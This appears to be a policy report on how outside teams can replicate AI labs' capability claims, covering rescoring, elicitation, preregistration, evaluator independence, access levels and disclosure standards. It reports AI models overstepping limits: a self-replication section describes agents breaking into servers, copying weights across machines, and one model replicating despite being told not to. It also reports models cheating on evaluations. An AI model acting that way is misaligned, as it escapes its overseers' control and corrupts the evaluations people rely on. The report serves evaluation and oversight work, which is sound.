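| Rerunning the lab's package | Checkpoint, tasks, harness, prompts, budget and scoring program | Nothing, though chance still varies the results |
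| The team's own elicitation on the same tasks | Checkpoint, tasks, success rule and budget | Harness, prompts, tools and strategy |
| New tasks for the same capability | Checkpoint and the written claim | Tasks, detailed scoring and elicitation |

When a team rescores transcripts and agrees with the lab, it confirms that the lab counted correctly. If they disagree, either someone made a mistake or the success rule can be read in more than one way. The team needs full records to rescore well. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of 300 agent tasks, keeps a trace of each run, system logs and snapshots of the environment. It reports that grading without seeing how the run unfolded missed 44% of the safety violations that the full method found. That figure assumes the full method is correct, but it is a good reason to ask for more than final answers.

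If a rerun of the lab's package gives a similar score, the original result was probably not a fluke and the lab has probably supplied everything needed to reproduce it. However, any flaw in the harness or the tasks will have affected both results. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the most likely causes are an undisclosed setting or a different checkpoint.

A team that does its own elicitation can find out whether the lab tried hard enough. If the team's score is much higher and the successes are genuine, the lab underestimated the model. A lower score is much less informative, because the team may have built a worse harness. Agreement is most convincing when the team and the lab used very different methods and both scores stopped rising before the budget ran out.

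New tasks test whether the claim is true of the capability or only of the lab's task set. They also reduce the risk that the model saw the answers in training. Agreement on new tasks is the strongest support a claim can get, but disagreement is hard to interpret, since the new tasks may differ in difficulty or measure something slightly different. The team can narrow down the cause by running the lab's harness on the new tasks and an older model on both sets. If both models score 20 points higher on the new tasks, those tasks are probably just easier.

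### Which to do first

A sensible default is to work down the table. Each step leaves a few more choices to the teams, so when results diverge they have fewer possible causes to check. A team that begins with new tasks and its own harness and gets 60% where the lab got 15% may spend the rest of its access finding out why. Rescoring takes few resources and doesn't require the model, so teams can finish it before their access begins. They can often see from the failed runs where a better harness would help.

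One objection to this order is that it can use up scarce time on steps that matter little, since a perfect rerun of a badly designed test proves almost nothing. Teams can limit this by rerunning only a sample, perhaps five of the 40 networks, and using most of their access for elicitation.

The other objection is that a team may copy the lab's approach after studying its transcripts and harness, much as analysts in other fields moved towards the findings of reports they had read. If there are several teams, at least one should start its own elicitation without seeing the lab's methods or results. People who don't know which tasks the model failed should write the new tasks, which they can do while the others rescore.

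The choice of replication also depends on the claim. If a lab says its model can do something, rescoring and a rerun may be enough to test the claim. If it says the model cannot, and there is only one team with a few days to work, that team should quickly check that its setup works and then go straight to elicitation.

### Preregistration

Teams with this much freedom can end up choosing the rules after seeing the results. Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes it for experiments where AI agents replace human participants, and lists the choices researchers can use to steer a result.

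Her list runs from model selection to the final report. Researchers can switch model versions after seeing early results, or give one condition more tokens than another. They can retry failed runs selectively, drop refusals or count them as failures, and test several metrics but report only the most favourable. They can also leave out the pilot studies in which they found the prompt that worked.

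Vaccaro demonstrates this problem using anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models with different prompts, questions and other settings to make 2,430 versions of one experiment. Some versions showed no anchoring, some showed the reverse, and others showed a stronger effect than is typical in people. Some of this spread may reflect real differences between models, but a researcher who reported only a few versions could have supported almost any conclusion.

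In her template, researchers state the exact model version, settings, budget and prompts, the main outcome, and the rules for excluding runs and reaching a verdict. They must also disclose their pilot work and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. If later steps depend on early results, they write down the rule beforehand. For example, they might commit to using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

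Elicitation is hard to specify fully in such a plan, because nobody can list in advance the prompts and tools that will work. In a capability test, the teams should fix the tasks, success rule, total budget, threshold and treatment of refusals, and leave the harness, prompts and strategy open. They should also set a minimum amount of elicitation effort in advance, because a lab that hopes for a low score may be tempted to stop as soon as the score looks safe.

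If a lab calls a network secure against its model, and the model breaks in with one of the 50 harnesses a team tries, the success is real however long the search took. But if the team reports the highest success rate among 50 harnesses, luck has probably inflated that rate. The team can avoid this by developing the harness on one set of networks, freezing it, and counting successes on another set. In the invented case, the teams could draw ten extra networks for practice and keep the 40 for the final count.

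Vaccaro argues for preregistering even an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, though some researchers see little point in it. She says the low cost makes it easier to search for a preferred result and leave no trace. She gives a similar reply to those who would rather publish the code, since others can use it to reproduce the reported result but can't tell from it how many other versions the researchers tried.

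A dishonest team could still experiment first and register its plan afterwards. This is riskier for the team in AI testing, because the lab that serves the model will often have logs showing when the team's runs began. A public plan could also expose the test tasks, so the teams can instead give a sealed, dated copy to someone both sides trust.

### One word, several tests: models that copy themselves

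Claims about self-replication show how much confusion an undefined capability can cause. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two openly available models could copy themselves, although OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for their own more capable models. The researchers, from Fudan University, tested 32 models the following year, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) suggested that earlier tests had failed to draw out what models could do.

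Other groups measured different things under the same name. AISI's RepliBench covers the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) examines whether agents copy themselves without being told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) reports the newest full test.

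| Test | Instruction and help | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Told to copy itself; has its own files | A separate running copy on the same machine | 5 of 10 trials for one model, 9 of 10 for the other |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Told to copy itself; given login details and start-up scripts | A separate running copy in a second computing environment | 11 of 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials |
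| RepliBench, 2025 | Separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting weights out, running a copy and persisting | Success on each task, with no full run | Claude 3.7 Sonnet had better than even odds of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 task families |
| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Told to keep an overloaded service healthy; given a manual and control of the computing cluster | At least one new instance of the agent | 10 of 21 model versions succeeded every time |
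| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Told to break into a deliberately weak server and install a copy; given no login details | A working copy of an open model on that server | 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, 33% for GPT-5.4 |

The Fudan results are compatible with what OpenAI and Google reported. The companies had tested their own models on separate parts of the process, with a different open model as the one to be copied. The Fudan team tested other models on a complete run. It could not have tested the companies' models in the same way, because a copy that depends on the company's server is not independent. The team complains, fairly, that the companies disclosed too little about their harnesses. Without those details, nobody outside could tell whether better elicitation would have changed the companies' results.

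RepliBench cannot settle the question either, since a model may do well on most of the skills it tests and still fail a full run because of one weak step. But testers can see which step is weak, which they could not do from a single pass or fail result.

The Shanghai test is furthest from the ordinary meaning of the word. Its written definition requires an agent to copy its model weights, yet agents using Claude and Gemini models over the internet scored 100%. Those agents could start new instances of their own program but had no access to the weights. The task also required at least three instances for full success, so making copies was the correct response to the overload.

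Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, tried to separate ability from risk in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* by counting how often agents made more copies of themselves than the task needed. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial, but Qwen made too many copies every time and Claude never did.

An agent can look restrained on that measure, which counts the copies it makes, and still ignore an instruction not to make any. When the researchers told agents not to use any cluster resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, but Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in all ten trials. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting services down, so its results will describe a different situation.

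Air and colleagues' test is the closest to what most people would fear, because the model has to break into the second machine itself. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. In one demonstration, an open model copied its own weights through a chain of three more machines in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

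These results also depend on the definition. The servers had a single easy flaw and no defences, and the Claude and GPT models installed an open model instead of copying themselves. The published rates leave out refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. The 33% is a better estimate of what the model can do than the 15%, which reflects what a user would have got from it in this test.

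Researchers have since given the word another meaning. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a very small model writes the program that trains its successor, without copying any weights. A lab that says its model "cannot self-replicate" would have to specify which of these it tested. If only the lab can run the model, an outside team could check the claim only if the lab also provided a secure environment containing the model's real weights, or accepted a stand-in and limited the claim accordingly.

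## Choosing the teams and giving them access

Teams checking a claim about an unreleased model have to get access from the company that made the claim. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that labs usually invite or hire their outside evaluators, and largely control what they test, who pays, and what the public sees.

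### What makes a team independent

A replication team is most useful when it is free to publish a different answer from the lab's and unlikely to repeat the lab's mistakes. It can lose this independence in several ways, each with different signs.

A team paid by the lab has a reason to please it, because the team may want another contract. This would probably affect small choices, such as stopping elicitation once the score looks safe, and seldom lead to false numbers. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, lets some companies cover its costs. It discloses this funding and refuses any payment that depends on its results.

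A team that turns down a lab's money still isn't fully independent, because the lab can respond to criticism by withholding its next model. A record of published disagreement is therefore good evidence of independence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was still getting employee-like access.

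Ownership and other business create similar ties. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that no frontier lab owns or governs and that do no other significant business with one. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture would fail that condition if it did much other work for Anthropic.

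A veto over publication is harder to detect, because readers don't see a report that never appears. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the staff were checking only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. These terms were still better than those for METR's early work with GPT-4 and Claude, when it had no right to disclose its findings outside the labs.

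When several teams replicate a claim, a lab's veto over their reports can do more harm than having no replication. Suppose three teams measure a success rate of about 15% and a fourth gets 58%. If the lab blocks the fourth report, readers see three teams agree and become more confident in a false claim. Teams can reduce this danger by announcing their participation before they start and securing the right to explain what limited their work. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, obtained that right from OpenAI for the project it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

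Rival labs have the skills to test each other's models, but mixed motives. One might exaggerate the dangers of a competitor's model, or go easy on a competitor that will soon test its model in return. The remedy is to rely on evidence that others can check, such as a transcript of the model breaking into a network.

Even teams with no such ties can make the same mistake if they share tools or guidance. OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex. If such a guide contained a fault, the teams that followed it would get similar scores, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find that their runs had failed for the same avoidable reason.

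Teams can be similar in their people as well as their tools. Kalkar and colleagues report that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff and contractors. They cite a warning that shared social networks and similar ideas about AI risk could produce a "monoculture".

A team that depends on someone else's platform can also be less independent than it looks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who controls the computing power and model access in a joint test, and whether participants can publish, replicate and continue the work. In a joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya got its access through the exercise, and the public record does not give the duration or renewal terms of that access. A team in that position may be unable to rerun its tests once the exercise ends.

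### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 in 2025 as a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio helped write the standard and explains how it applies the main requirements:

- **Access and resources.** The evaluator needs enough of both for the question at hand. SecureBio asks for snapshots close to the version the lab will deploy, and for others without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, it says so publicly.
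- **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator discloses its funding and other ties, accepts no payment that depends on the findings, and gives the developer no control over its work.
- **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the public report.
- **Transparent methods.** The report identifies the tests, harness, tools, model configurations and access period.
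- **Sensitive information.** The evaluator may withhold hazardous or proprietary details. The developer may point out confidential material but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.

The standard also states that testers often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially novel system.

These conditions protect each evaluation separately. Four teams could all meet them and still share a harness, so the organiser of a replication also has to check for overlap. SecureBio goes beyond the standard by keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing scores on these with scores on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the tasks that others have seen, those tasks may have leaked into its training data.

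The Forum's letter comes closer to proposing replication. It calls on labs to embed several evaluation organisations and to encourage them to report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. But the letter spreads these organisations across different risk areas, so a lab could comply by having one organisation test cyberattack capabilities and another test biology capabilities, without having a second organisation test either.

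### How many teams, and with what skills

The letter gives no number of teams, but simple statistics offer a guide. The earlier formula for the variance of an average score assumed that the teams' choices were unrelated. If the shifts those choices cause have a correlation of ρ between any two teams, the variance becomes

τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*) + σ²/(*kn*)

where, as before, τ is the between-team spread, σ the standard deviation of a single run, *k* the number of teams and *n* the number of runs each does. More teams shrink everything except τ²ρ, which is the error they share. The table uses a τ of 10 percentage points and ignores chance error. Its last column applies to claims that a model cannot do something, and assumes that each team independently has a 40% chance of finding a method that works.

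| Teams | Standard error, unrelated teams | Standard error, ρ = 0.5 | Chance that at least one team finds the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 40% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 64% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 78% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 87% |
| 8 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 98% |

Two unrelated teams give a more precise average than eight teams that share half their error, so it is usually better to add a team with different tools and training than another like those already taking part. Three teams seem reasonable for a claim that will decide a release, provided at least one builds its own harness without the lab's guidance. Further teams soon add little benefit, but each one makes more work for the lab.

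Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. They argue that evaluators also need people skilled in adversarial testing, data analysis and interviewing, and people who know the field where the system will operate. To test a claim about breaking into company networks, a team would want a professional penetration tester, an engineer who can build harnesses, and a statistician. Without the penetration tester, the team may not notice that the model stopped one step short of success.

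Credentials don't prove that a team can elicit a capability. Kalkar and colleagues suggest independent proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take. An organiser could adapt this by giving each team an older model that others have already shown can break into certain networks. If a team can't get the older model to break into them, its failure with the new model is little evidence that the new model lacks the capability.

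They also propose a standing arrangement for disputed findings, in which a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work would review the result or run further tests, paid from a reserve fund. The panel would give an independent second opinion only after someone objected, so it would not review a mistaken but reassuring result that both the lab and its evaluator accepted.

### Access levels

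How much a team can do depends on what the lab gives it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Black-box access lets testers send the model prompts and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access also gives them a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each token, and lets them train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and alter all the model's internal activity and choose the goal of any further training. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes dangerous abilities harder to miss. Extra training can bring out skills that prompts do not, and token probabilities let testers estimate performance from fewer runs.

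They combine these into three access levels. The last column below applies their levels to the four kinds of replication described earlier.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the lab's tests | Time | Replication it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals | Brief statements about results and elicitation | At least 20 business days | New tasks for the same capability |
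| AL2 | Grey-box | Detailed description of methods; settings used to run the model | At least 20 business days | New tasks with stronger elicitation; an approximate rerun |
| AL3 | White-box | Full reports and transcripts; design of the harness | More than 20 business days | Rescoring; a close rerun; the team's own elicitation on the same tasks |

Rescoring doesn't require access to the model, but it becomes possible only at AL3 because each level sets both how much information a team receives and how deeply it can access the model. Charnock and colleagues allow labs to mix levels, so a lab could supply full transcripts with only black-box access to the model. For an exact rerun, the lab would also have to share its tasks and scoring program, which none of the levels lists.

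They recommend AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the labs, but in January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. For a claim about what users could do with the model, AL2 is probably enough, because it gives testers more access than most users have. White-box access matters more if the model might be hiding an ability, since its internal activity may show signs that it is failing on purpose.

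### A stable checkpoint and a version without refusals

Replication also requires access to the same model over time. Labs often update a model during testing. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. If two teams test different checkpoints, a difference in their scores may come from the model rather than the teams. Charnock and colleagues therefore want testers to keep access to a model even after newer versions replace it. A lab could store the tested checkpoint and promise to reopen it for a year, so that teams can rerun the tasks on which they disagreed.

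Refusals can make teams' results disagree for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, as GPT-5.4's two possible success rates in the self-replication test showed. Giving every team a version without refusals removes this source of disagreement. Teams also need the ordinary version with safeguards, because the training that removes refusals may change other behaviour and because the public will use the ordinary version. METR received both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

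### How long outside testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, is the fullest public list of testing times. Miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked the entries, and included only cases with a published duration. The table shows the list's main cases since August 2025, with METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 added.

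| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |

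All of these are shorter than the 20 business days required for AL1, so none of the tests would reach even that level. Charnock and colleagues find that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods, build a harness suited to the task, or repeat failed tests. Those steps distinguish a replication from a quick check. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments to take too long to develop. Kalkar and colleagues propose making "insufficient evidence" an official finding in such cases, so that labs don't benefit from limiting access.

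Some evaluators now have more time. In September 2026, the heads of several labs called for evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic then made an arrangement with METR, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, with access limited to an agreed scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

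Apollo Research's team will spend its four months studying whether models try to subvert the systems that control them, so it will not replicate a claim about cyberattack or biology. But the same arrangement could help with such claims, because a team that has already run its harness on earlier checkpoints could test the final one in days.

### What companies and governments have promised

Most labs have promised little in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria, including whether third parties replicate the company's evaluations. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score only 54%.

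A company's overall score doesn't show how it did on replication alone. The wording of the frameworks is more informative. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a promise. The scores measure written commitments, so a lab may do more or less in practice than it has promised. Some companies have also revised their frameworks since.

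The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a lab's claims or add independent methods, but only "where appropriate". A company that can decide whether one outside test is appropriate is under little pressure to arrange a second.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, companies that sign must give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time, and the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most evaluation methods. They also read it as requiring labs to share relevant test sets and past results. The European Commission may get much deeper access for its own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that draft rules from the spring would cover model weights, hosting infrastructure, and every level of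 access a company gives its employees.

The firmest requirement in the United States is Illinois's SB 315, which will make large frontier developers commission an independent audit every year from 2028. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish summaries. The audits check compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a lab had followed its testing procedure without repeating any of the tests.

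Other states have not gone as far. California's SB 813 creates an official designation for evaluators but does not require any company to use one. Connecticut will approve up to five organisations in a pilot scheme. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months. Several companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

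Neither Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American measures nor Charnock and colleagues' reading of the EU code describes a requirement that two teams test the same claim. A lab could meet every requirement they list with one competent evaluator per risk.

### Speed, cost and security

Labs release models so often that a replication lasting a month may describe a version few people still use. Several teams working at the same time need not take longer than one, and standing teams can keep their staff, contracts and test suites ready between releases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the UK, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, has published guidance for outside evaluators that would help different teams prepare. For a minor update, teams could rerun a sample of the tasks and do a full replication only if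 the scores change.

Prepared suites go out of date, though. METR began testing GPT-5.6 Sol on its existing tasks and found so much cheating that METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A standing team may not have time to create new tasks.

A team that returns to the same lab for every release may also become too comfortable with it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators, but each new evaluator has to learn the lab's systems, which loses some of the time saved by keeping standing teams. With three teams, an organiser could replace one at a time.

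The computing cost of a replication can be modest. In the invented cyber case, ten attempts on each of 40 networks at $50 an attempt would cost $20,000 per team. Staff are the larger expense, since five specialists working for 20 business days provide 100 days of scarce expert labour. METR, a leading evaluator, was able to raise commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, a proposal in Tech Policy Press, argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the whole field and that the labs should pay into a common fund. This would also weaken the financial tie between a lab and the team that tests it, as long as the labs did not control who received the money.

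A fund cannot quickly produce more experts, so organisers have to choose which claims to replicate. France's AI evaluation institute, in advice that UK AISI summarises, recommends starting with the tests that matter most to a decision. For replication, that means choosing claims where the opposite result would delay a release or change its safeguards. However, a lab choosing the claims would be tempted to offer those it was most sure of, and even an impartial organiser might pass over a claim that seemed unimportant until an attack showed that it mattered.

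The security objection is harder to answer, because every additional team is another possible source of leaks. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues reply that testers can do most of their work through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers. Labs can add temporary accounts, activity logs and personnel checks, or have testers read sensitive documents on site.

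Some of these controls make a team less independent. If testers work on the lab's devices, the lab may be able to see their notes and tasks. It could then train its next model on any new tasks, making them useless for later tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that current methods don't protect evaluators' secrets as well as they should. MINT Lab describes a pilot in which, Google DeepMind staff write, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools must become more efficient before labs can rely on them at scale. This matters for long agentic tests, which require a lot of computation.

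The version without refusals carries the most direct risk, since a dishonest tester could use it to plan a real attack. A lab might therefore let only one team use it, on the lab's own premises. The other teams' scores would then depend on both the model's ability and how often it refused, and if those scores were lower, nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to refusals.

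## What the lab must disclose, and to whom

A team with the right checkpoint and plenty of time still can't replicate a lab's test without knowing how the lab ran it. The cancer biologists had this problem with every experiment they set out to repeat. System cards can leave out just as much detail, and two published lists specify what they should contain.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The score covers only the reporting, so a lab that fully describes a bad test can still get full marks. OpenAI published a shorter list in May 2026, with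 six items for tests in which a model acts as an agent.

### The full list

The table combines the two lists. The last column gives the mistake a reader or a second team could make if the lab omitted the details.

| Group | What another team needs to know | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System | Exact checkpoint, reasoning setting, which safeguards were on, and how the tested model differs from the released one | Applying a score to a model the lab never tested |
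| Tasks | Number of tasks, how the lab chose them, the threat they represent, a sample task with its answer, and any changes to a public test | Taking an easy, narrow or altered test for a standard one |
| Harness and tools | Prompts, tools, memory, retries and internet access | Mistaking a weak or broken harness for a weak model |
| Budget and attempts | Tokens, turns, time and cost, attempts per task, and how the lab combined the attempts | Relying on a limit that an attacker would not face |
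| Elicitation tried | Strategies, extra training, staff time, attempts to get past safeguards, and whether scores were still rising | Mistaking a lack of effort for a lack of ability |
| Scoring and exclusions | Success rule, who or what graded, how far graders agreed, and the treatment of refusals, crashes and reward hacking | Missing that the lab moved the score by choosing which runs to count |
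| Human comparison | Number of people, their expertise and recruitment, and their time, tools and pay | Overrating a model that beat a rushed or unqualified group |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs, margin of error, and results under other settings | Treating luck as a real difference |
| Link from score to conclusion | Which results would have changed the verdict, when the lab decided this, what other evidence it used, and who disagreed | Accepting a verdict that the lab would have reached whatever the score |

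The name of a model or test is seldom enough to identify it. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to its system card for GPT-6 Astra saying it had updated some of its alignment tests, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. A team that ran the new versions and compared its scores with those in the main text would be comparing results from different tests. Researchers have also often left out the reasoning setting, which controls whether or how long a model works through a problem before it answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI models, found that reporting this setting became common only in 2025 and 2026.

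Automated graders can favour answers from models of their own family, so McCaslin and colleagues ask labs to name the grading model and state whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. They also ask labs that compare a model with people to report how much time the participants had, what tools they could use, and how the lab motivated them. If participants made little effort, their low scores would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

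The link from score to conclusion is the hardest item to supply, because the thresholds are often vague. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets two conditions for Critical cyber capability, one of which is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A second team can't test a claim about that threshold until OpenAI states how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

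### Where the two lists differ

STREAM covers several things that OpenAI's list omits, including the human comparison, the margin of error, and agreement between graders. It also covers what evidence would have overturned the lab's conclusion, and whether the lab registered this beforehand with a credible outside body. Labs must also report how long their safety staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

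OpenAI's list is stronger on the ways an agent's score can mislead. OpenAI asks how testers looked for reward hacking, for signs that the model detected that it was being tested, for deliberate underperformance, and for test answers in the training data. STREAM has no criterion for any of these. OpenAI also asks for the cost of the runs and, where it applies, the expected cost per success.

The lists also differ on secrecy. OpenAI makes its whole list "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and names no substitute for what a lab withholds. Under STREAM, a lab can leave out hazardous details without losing credit, but only if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. STREAM's rule is better for replication because at least one outsider will have seen the missing details.

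Neither list requires the lab to hand over its transcripts, harness or scoring program. Both are for readers who want to judge a report, and a team that wants to repeat the test needs more than they require. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not be enough to replicate every result, because the lab may have used private models, harnesses or tests.

### What labs have left out

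In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately. All three researchers then settled the differences and asked the companies for comments.

They counted 23 criteria, because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives (for human or automated grading, for example). Each of 16 criteria was met, in part or in full, by at least one report, and no report met any of the other seven. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion. The reports met far fewer criteria for individual tests than these totals suggest. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test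 and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19.

One of their examples shows how a missing detail can mislead a second team. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, when asked to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 had improved on o1. OpenAI stated which format it used but didn't explain how it affected the results. If it had omitted the format, a team that got 44% with the recommended version might have reported a failed replication.

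Reed and colleagues also added human scores to Google's results, which Google had compared only with those of earlier Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Google's readers could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

Three people who had helped write STREAM did this small audit of old reports. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so reports from other companies were probably worse. Their overall impression was that reporting has become more detailed over time.

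In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which covers models from the same period, Stein-Perlman argues that companies published strong results and then declared the models safe without explaining why. Better documentation would not answer this criticism. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create biological threats. Yet o3 had matched or clearly beaten human experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model could not already give such help. Anthropic ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities in Opus 4, but for one group of three simulated networks it reported only that the model did "generally" better than a predecessor that had passed two of them.

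Stein-Perlman doesn't show that these models were dangerous. The companies may have had good reasons that they left unpublished, but a second team cannot test those reasons unless the companies state them.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI companies on 100 indicators, many of which have nothing to do with safety tests, such as whether a company discloses the wages it pays for data labour. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

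Part of that fall reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the organisers added indicators, tightened others, and scored four companies for the first time. More important for replication, companies tend to publish the results of their capability and risk tests but disclose much less about methods, reproducibility, outside involvement, and the overlap between test questions and training data. A second team therefore usually knows the result it is trying to reproduce but not how the lab got it.

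### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much reporting has improved since those audits. One of its main claims is that the model does not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model would cross it by doing the work of the few world-leading experts now needed to develop such weapons. The table compares the evidence for this claim with the full list.

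| Group | What Anthropic disclosed | What a second team would still need |
|---|---|---|
| System | Final version for the automated CB-2 tests; an earlier version without safeguards for most work with experts | How far the two versions differ in ability |
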